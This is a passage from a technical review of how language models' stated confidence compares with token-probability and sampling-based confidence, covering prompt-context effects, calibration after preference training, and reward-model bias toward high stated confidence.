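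Results from base models also fit the idea that a chat model's usual way of replying lowers its bare token scores. When Kim and Kang repeated the experiment with the five matching base models, the average change in the ECE gap was 0.140, about half as large as before, and token AUROC rose in only nine of 20 settings. But this evidence is weak because the base models often didn't follow the requested format, and only 12% of Ministral's answers and 16% of Llama's were usable.

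*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) had already compared confidence in the same answer under different prompts. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on 11 models and found that most gave similar scores when the instruction's wording changed. This doesn't contradict the larger changes here, because their prompts were variants of the same task and they didn't compare a bare question with a prompt that asks for confidence.

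### Multiple-choice answers

The context mattered much less when the models saw the options and replied with a letter. Kim and Kang tested this format on SciQ and MMLU, using one prompt that asked for a letter and a probability and another that asked only for a letter. Across the ten settings, the ECE gap changed by 0.071 on average. In every setting, the same score had the higher AUROC in both contexts.

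Both prompts told the model to reply without explanation, so they shared the instruction that had mattered most for open questions. Listing the options also removes most alternative wordings of an answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that nearly all the probability went to the listed options when the prompt labelled them and included one solved example.

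Qwen3.5 9B was an exception. Its ECE gap changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU, while the average change for the other models was 0.027. Qwen answered 96.4% of the SciQ questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for very little of its ECE. For the ECE to change by 0.343, the letter probabilities must have been far too low in one of the two contexts. Multiple choice therefore reduces the risk from the scoring context but doesn't remove it.

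These results suggest that the high AUROC of letter probabilities in the medical study by Bentegeac and colleagues doesn't depend on their particular prompt. Free-form short answers are more sensitive to the prompt, and the 2023 claim is based on answers of that kind.

### Which context to use

The "Guess:" slot has an advantage because the models produced the answers there. They picked the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding), which tends to favor answers with a high probability under that exact prompt. To measure the effect, Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question by asking for only a short answer. The two answers differed on 59.5% of the questions, and on those, the original answer's token score in the "Guess:" slot was 0.318 higher than the second answer's. Across all questions, the two answers had almost equal scores in the bare context.

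This selection effect explains some of the rise in the token score but not all of the improvement in how well it ranks answers. The researchers repeated the main comparison with the second set of answers, which the models had not generated in the "Guess:" slot. Token AUROC still rose from 0.573 in the bare context to 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot. The ECE gap changed by 0.181 on average, and there were six fully supported reversals on ECE and four on AUROC.

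The token score's AUROC on the second set of answers was highest, at 0.775, under the prompt that generated them, compared with 0.708 for stated confidence. In the main experiment, the token score also ranked answers better than stated confidence when both came from the generating prompt (0.757 against 0.702).

For someone deciding whether to trust a reply, the most useful comparison is usually with the token probabilities under the prompt that generated it. The model used these probabilities to write the answer, and some software can return them without a second pass. A score from the bare context measures how likely the model would have been to write those exact words under a different prompt.

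The bare token score is also a poor substitute for the sampled frequency that Tian and colleagues used. They grouped sampled answers by meaning, so "The first president was George Washington" would count towards "George Washington". The bare score for "George Washington" leaves out the probability of the longer sentence. Anyone who repeats the 2023 experiment on an open model with bare scores will therefore compare stated confidence with a baseline that can be much lower than the original.

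Recalibrating on labelled data only partly solves the problem. After Kim and Kang recalibrated the token score separately in each context with isotonic regression, the average Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the "Guess:" slot. The gap remains because recalibration cannot restore information that the bare score lacks.

A correction fitted in one context also fails in the other. A correction fitted in the "Guess:" slot and applied to bare scores gave a Brier score 0.124 worse than one fitted to bare scores. In the opposite direction, the Brier score was 0.149 worse. Both scores were about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. A company that fits a temperature with one prompt may need to refit it after rewriting the prompt.

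### Other choices in the token score

The method of combining token probabilities mattered less than the context. In each setting, Kim and Kang subtracted the smallest ECE gap across the three contexts from the largest. This difference averaged 0.292, and rose to 0.336 when they added a second way of combining the token probabilities. For AUROC, the difference grew only from 0.219 to 0.230, but the number of settings in which the verdict depended on these choices rose from 14 to 17.

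An earlier version of the paper, with three models and 12 settings, compared using the first token alone with using the mean over the whole answer. Switching between them changed which score had the lower ECE in one setting and which had the higher AUROC in four. The metrics can react differently because a change that barely affects the average score can still reorder answers with similar scores.

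Changing how ECE is calculated made little difference. Three alternatives without fixed bins moved the gap by 0.027 or less on average, and only one of them changed which score was better, in a single setting. The number of ECE reversals between contexts stayed at eight with anywhere from five to 50 bins. Binning can explain small differences between studies, but not reversals like these.

A more serious mistake is to score the reference answer instead of the model's own. If the model answers "John Adams" and the researcher reads the probability of "George Washington", the score doesn't measure confidence in the answer that was graded. In the "Guess:" slot, this lowered the mean token score from 0.732 to 0.273. It raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, because the reference usually has a low probability when the model has written something else. The improvement has no practical use, because the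 score requires the correct answer, which is already enough to check the model's answer directly.

### How wording affects stated confidence

One reason to ask a model for its confidence is that its response should depend on the claim rather than the wording. Kim and Kang tested this by placing answers of their choice after "Guess:" and having the model supply only the probability. TriviaQA lists several acceptable forms of each answer, including a standard one. The models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form than for the first alternative listed, although both were correct.

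Familiar wording may explain much of this. When the model's own answer was correct, it matched the standard form in 77% of cases and the first alternative in 18%. The effect ranged from 0.030 for Llama 3 8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5 9B.

Whether the answer was right made a smaller difference. The researchers compared the correct reference answer with a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average and 0.074 more on TriviaQA. With the first alternative form instead of the standard one, the wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence than the correct one on TriviaQA.

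But about three-quarters of these pairs came from questions that the model had got wrong, so it often lacked the knowledge to tell the two answers apart. The correct answer's average lead was 0.036 on those questions, so it must have been about 0.11 on the rest to give the overall average of 0.056. The models also gave an average confidence of only 0.183 to answers taken from unrelated questions. Their stated confidence therefore depends on an answer's content, but it is poor at separating correct answers from believable mistakes.

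These tests showed less preference for the model's own answers than Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. On questions the model had answered correctly, its stated confidence in its own answer and in a differently worded reference answer differed by only 0.005. The experiments aren't equivalent, because every answer here appeared in the model's own reply, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the answer between the model's message and the user's.

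### Larger models and the limits of the evidence

Kim and Kang repeated the main comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and with Ministral 3 14B. To save computation, they gave the largest model only the first 250 questions from each of three sets. The effect of the context didn't shrink. The average change ranged from 0.306 to 0.359 for the ECE gap and from 0.202 to 0.295 for the AUROC gap. Seven of the 16 settings had a fully supported reversal on ECE, and five had one on AUROC.

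The result also held when the prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. That test had six fully supported reversals on each metric, but Llama 3 8B often omitted the probability label, and only 26% of its replies were usable.

The experiment included no closed models, and its larger-model runs were checks, not a systematic study of scale. The 2023 result was strongest for gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so the scoring context may matter less for models like those. The experiment also covers only short answers in English. In long replies, code and conversations with several turns, it is also unclear which words make up the answer.

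Since the researchers varied prompts and not training, their results say nothing about whether RLHF caused the differences between the two scores.

### What published comparisons report

To find out how often papers state the scoring context, Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published papers that compare self-reported confidence with a score based on token probabilities or repeated samples. Some papers used several methods, so the review has 15 entries. They counted a paper as stating the context only if someone repeating the work could tell both what preceded the answer and where the answer appeared.

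Eight of the 12 studies state the context for every method reviewed. Lin and colleagues (2022) and Müller and colleagues state it for some methods. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues state it in full, though readers can infer roughly what they did.

Of the 11 entries with a stated context, six measured token probabilities under a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five under one that did. For example, Ni et al. and Tao et al. read token probabilities from replies to prompts that also asked for confidence, whereas Kumar et al. used a plain multiple-choice prompt. None of the 12 studies compared the two kinds of prompt on the same answers.

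The counts depend on the judgment of the one person who rated the papers. An earlier version of the review found five studies that never stated their context, but Kim and Kang reclassified several after rereading them. The 22 candidate papers came from web searches, reviewers' suggestions and related reading, and didn't include the direct comparisons by Shrivastava and colleagues or Bentegeac and colleagues. Kim and Kang therefore present the review as evidence that practice varies, not as an estimate of how common the omission is. They also stress that it doesn't show any published conclusion to be wrong.

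In their reporting checklist, the researchers recommend stating whose answer the model rated, which string received the token score, how the token probabilities were combined, and what prompt and position preceded the answer. They also recommend reporting the calibration metric and the rules for extracting and grading answers. Of the 15 entries in the review, 12 state which string was scored and 11 state the context. The rule for combining tokens applies to only nine entries, and seven of those state it.

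## Why the two scores can differ after preference training

Differences in prompts, questions and metrics explain many of the conflicting results, but preference training could also affect the two scores differently. It may make token probabilities too extreme, and it may reward models for stating high confidence. The stated number may also reflect information that token probabilities lack. Researchers have found some evidence for each possibility, though mostly in experiments that tracked only one score through training.

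### How training sharpens token probabilities

Suppose a base model assigns 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another on each of 100 questions. The more likely answer is right on 60 of them, so the model's token confidence is perfectly calibrated. After preference training, the model assigns the same two answers 95% and 5%. The more likely answer to each question hasn't changed, so accuracy is still 60%, but token confidence is now 35 percentage points too high.

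Repeated sampling would show the same overconfidence. With ten samples per question, the number Tian and colleagues used, all ten would agree on fewer than 1% of the questions for the base model and on about 60% for the tuned one.

A very slight preference can be enough to cause this change. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a parameter β sets its strength. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

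p_tuned(y) ∝ p_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Going from 60/40 to 95/5 multiplies the odds by 12.7, which takes a reward difference of 2.54 × β. If β is 0.05, that is only 0.13. Developers usually fit reward models so that a difference of d means people prefer the first answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which here is 53%. A preference of 53 to 47 could therefore turn 60/40 into 95/5, though real training may stop well before this optimum.

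Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute poor calibration to preference collapse, in which a model's relative probability for the preferred response exceeds the share of people who prefer it. They argue that this also occurs on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

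On a mix of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, the letter probabilities of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an ECE between 0.142 and 0.201. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to between 0.060 and 0.113. Fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled questions, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, lowered it to between 0.024 and 0.065 and slightly raised accuracy.

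These results are consistent with the explanation but are only a weak test of it. Xiao and colleagues chose the four models because they were poorly calibrated, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. This selection is hard to reconcile with their claim that the problem is universal. Three of the models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses and no separate reward model. The paper lists the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model, although its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. The main experiments also don't check whether models with stronger preference collapse are worse calibrated.

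Sharpening can preserve the ranking of answers. If the base model is split 90/10 on a second question and the same reward difference applies, the tuned model gives its top answer 99.1% on that question and 95% on the first, so the order stays the same. If the reward difference on the second question is only 0.5 × β, its top answer gets 93.7% and ranks below the first question's. Preference collapse can leave AUROC intact or damage it, depending on how much the rewards vary between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness. The high AUROC of GPT-4o's letter probabilities on medical questions suggests that preference training preserved most of the order in that model.

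### Whether sampled meanings stay calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the 2023 baseline more closely in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Like Tian and colleagues, they grouped sampled answers by meaning and measured how often each meaning appeared, but they took 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. They call a model semantically calibrated if the share of samples with the most common meaning matches how often that meaning is right.

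The researchers argue that pretraining should produce this kind of calibration without anyone aiming for it. Suppose a model gives 70% to its most likely meaning on questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting probability away from every wording of that meaning, until its total is 60%, would lower the average training loss by

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023

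per question. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such improvements whenever they are easy to learn, for which they have only partial proofs.

The improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first word. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict that spread on GSM8K's maths problems. Models that predicted it more accurately were also better calibrated.

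The wider results mostly fit the theory. Nearly all the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The theory applies to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but not to RLHF or DPO, whose losses don't penalize a mismatch between probability and accuracy.

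Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after subsequent DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that preference training, rather than instruction tuning in general, worsens the calibration of sampled frequencies. But it covers only one small model, and DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

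Preference training can improve calibration when models write out their reasoning before answering. On maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. A base model might reach the right answer in 60% of its attempts and give many different wrong answers in the rest. Its most common answer is then almost always right, but that answer's share is only 0.60. If preference training raises the share to 0.95, confidence moves closer to accuracy. Tuned models that reasoned first were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a harder maths set. Sharpening should therefore harm calibration most on short factual questions like those used in 2023, which may help explain why sampled frequency did so much better in later studies of reasoning.

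Nakkiran and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, so their results can explain why the 2023 baseline was overconfident, but not why the stated numbers were closer to accuracy. Even stating 85% confidence for every answer would give an ECE of 0.25 in the first example, against 0.35 for the token probabilities.

### What the stated number draws on

A model states its confidence after processing its own answer, so the number could reflect more than the probabilities that produced the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) examines the internals of three open models to find where this number comes from: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B.

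In the main experiments, Gemma answered TriviaQA questions. A second prompt then showed it each question and answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence phrases. The experiments tested whether Gemma computes its confidence only at the end of the request or has already computed it by the line break. Gemma processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

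The researchers changed the model's activations, the values it computes internally at each token, in several ways:

- They added a pattern that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence answers. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the last token of the prompt, it worked best later, in layers 30 to 35.
- They replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, which pushed confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back.
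- They replaced the activations at the line break with an average, which partly disrupted the model's choice of phrase.
- They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the stated confidence fell. Copying them from another high-confidence question did not have this effect.
- They used a shorter prompt and stopped the last token from drawing on the line break. This changed up to about 21% of the ratings. When they instead cut its access to the question and answer, about 10% changed, no more than in a control test.

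The same changes to the token just after the line break had little or no effect. Together, the experiments are good evidence that these models form a confidence signal at the end of the answer and use it later when they state their confidence as a number or phrase. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen and Magistral, in Gemma on maths and MMLU questions, and in Gemma when it had to give a number from 0 to 100.

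The researchers then tested how much of this signal token probabilities explain. Six measures based on the answer's token log-probabilities, including their average, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained another 38%, so the stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities.

Some caution is warranted about the size of the difference. The activations have thousands of values and the token measures only six, so the activations can also capture the topic of a question or the style of an answer. The analysis was also linear, so it could miss part of a curved relation between log-probability and confidence.

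A signal can help explain the stated number without helping to predict whether the answer is right. Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer. Some of the extra information in stated confidence may concern things other than correctness, such as how familiar the wording is. Kim and Kang's models, for example, stated more confidence in the standard form of a correct answer than in an alternative form. Kumaran and colleagues also didn't compare their models with the base versions, so they can't tell whether preference training creates or strengthens the signal.

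A small model can also have useful internal information that its stated confidence barely reflects. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. Its first-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.701, and a simple classifier trained on its activations reached 0.837.

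Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to state confidences based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The preregistered version failed, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Its training data included only questions where the most common answer was right, so it contained almost no examples of low confidence. A second attempt, not preregistered, included all the questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. With shuffled confidence labels, AUROC was 0.501.

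This exploratory result on one small model suggests that stated confidence can be more informative if training includes examples of low confidence. But the fine-tuned model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The confidence labels also required an answer key, which ordinary preference training doesn't provide.

### Rewards for stating high confidence

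Preference training can also push stated confidence in the wrong direction. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models that pairs a better response with a worse one. They made two copies of a response and added a confidence from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, even when the response was the worse of its pair.

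All the reward models the researchers tested had this bias, though to different degrees. It was weaker when they removed the instruction that asked for a confidence score and explained its scale. When they gave the better response a low confidence score and the worse response a high one, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than before.

Leng and colleagues tested whether this bias reaches the chat model by training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. They started from supervised fine-tuned versions and trained each model in several ways. In one run, no training prompts asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. A third run used the same prompts as the second, but with a reward model they had corrected by training it to favor high confidence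 on better responses and low confidence on worse ones.

The table gives the ECE of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence when it answered without reasoning first. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published values, and implied confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

| Questions | Supervised only | PPO, no confidence requests | PPO, confidence requests | PPO, requests and corrected rewards |
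|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| Professional subjects in MMLU | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |
| Average implied confidence | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Average AUROC | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

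When trained with confidence requests and the original reward model, Llama stated almost full confidence every time. ECE rose on five of the six sets, and AUROC fell close to chance. Correcting the reward model lowered ECE on all six. Since the two runs used the same prompts, the difference is strong evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence.

PPO without confidence requests had a much smaller effect. It lowered Llama's ECE on four of the six sets, although the paper describes it as making calibration worse. Implied confidence rose slightly on every set, but accuracy rose more on those four. For Mistral, ECE rose on five sets, but never by more than about 0.02. RLHF therefore seems to inflate stated confidence more when the training prompts ask for it.

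Rewards also can't explain most of the overconfidence in these models, because the supervised version of Llama already had an average implied confidence of 94%. In Tao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3, base models also overstated their confidence, and post-training reduced the error. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models copy how people express confidence, which could explain why the models' stated confidence starts high.

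### Which comparison would separate the explanations

Sharpening and reward bias can occur together, and the larger effect then determines which score has the lower ECE. Suppose a tuned model is right 60% of the time, with an average token confidence of 0.95 and a stated confidence of 0.85. The stated confidence has the lower ECE. If biased rewards raise it to 0.99, the token confidence has the lower ECE, even though neither score has become better at identifying mistakes.

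| Explanation | Expected verdict | Results that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Training sharpens token probabilities | Stated number has lower raw ECE, and recalibration helps the token score | GPT models in 2023, open-weight models on multiple-choice SimpleQA |
| Stated number has extra information about correctness | Stated number ranks answers better, or adds to the token score | Few, since token scores usually ranked answers better when researchers scored the answer itself in a suitable prompt |
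| Training rewards high stated confidence | Token score has lower ECE on hard questions and ranks answers better | Medical questions, small models on MMLU-Pro |

These matches are loose because other causes could produce the same results. For example, a model that usually states 90% confidence will be overconfident on hard questions, with or without biased rewards.

A better test would measure both scores in the base, supervised and RLHF-tuned versions of one model. Nakkiran et al. compared all three versions, but only on sampled frequency. Leng et al. compared only the stated confidence of supervised and preference-trained versions. Tao et al. and Proskurina et al. measured both scores before and after tuning, but did not test the supervised version in between.

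All three versions of the model would answer the same factual questions and state their confidence. The researchers would measure token probabilities using the same prompt that produced the answer and take at least 50 samples per question. Each version would also need to score the same fixed set of answers, since a change in accuracy alone can change expected calibration error (ECE). Base models often ignore the requested format, so every version should get the same few worked examples.

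If sharpening is the main cause, ECE should stay low for both the token score and the sampled frequency after supervised fine-tuning, then rise after RLHF. A rise after supervised fine-tuning would suggest that instruction tuning is the cause instead. If biased rewards matter, average stated confidence on the fixed answers should rise between the supervised and RLHF versions, and rise more when the RLHF prompts ask for confidence.

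To test whether the stated number adds information that the token score lacks, the researchers would use labelled questions to predict correctness from the token score alone, then from both scores together, and compare the predictions on new questions. If adding the stated number helps equally in the supervised and RLHF versions, it carries extra information, but RLHF didn't add that information. If it helps only after RLHF, preference training has made the stated number more informative, which a lower ECE alone could not show.
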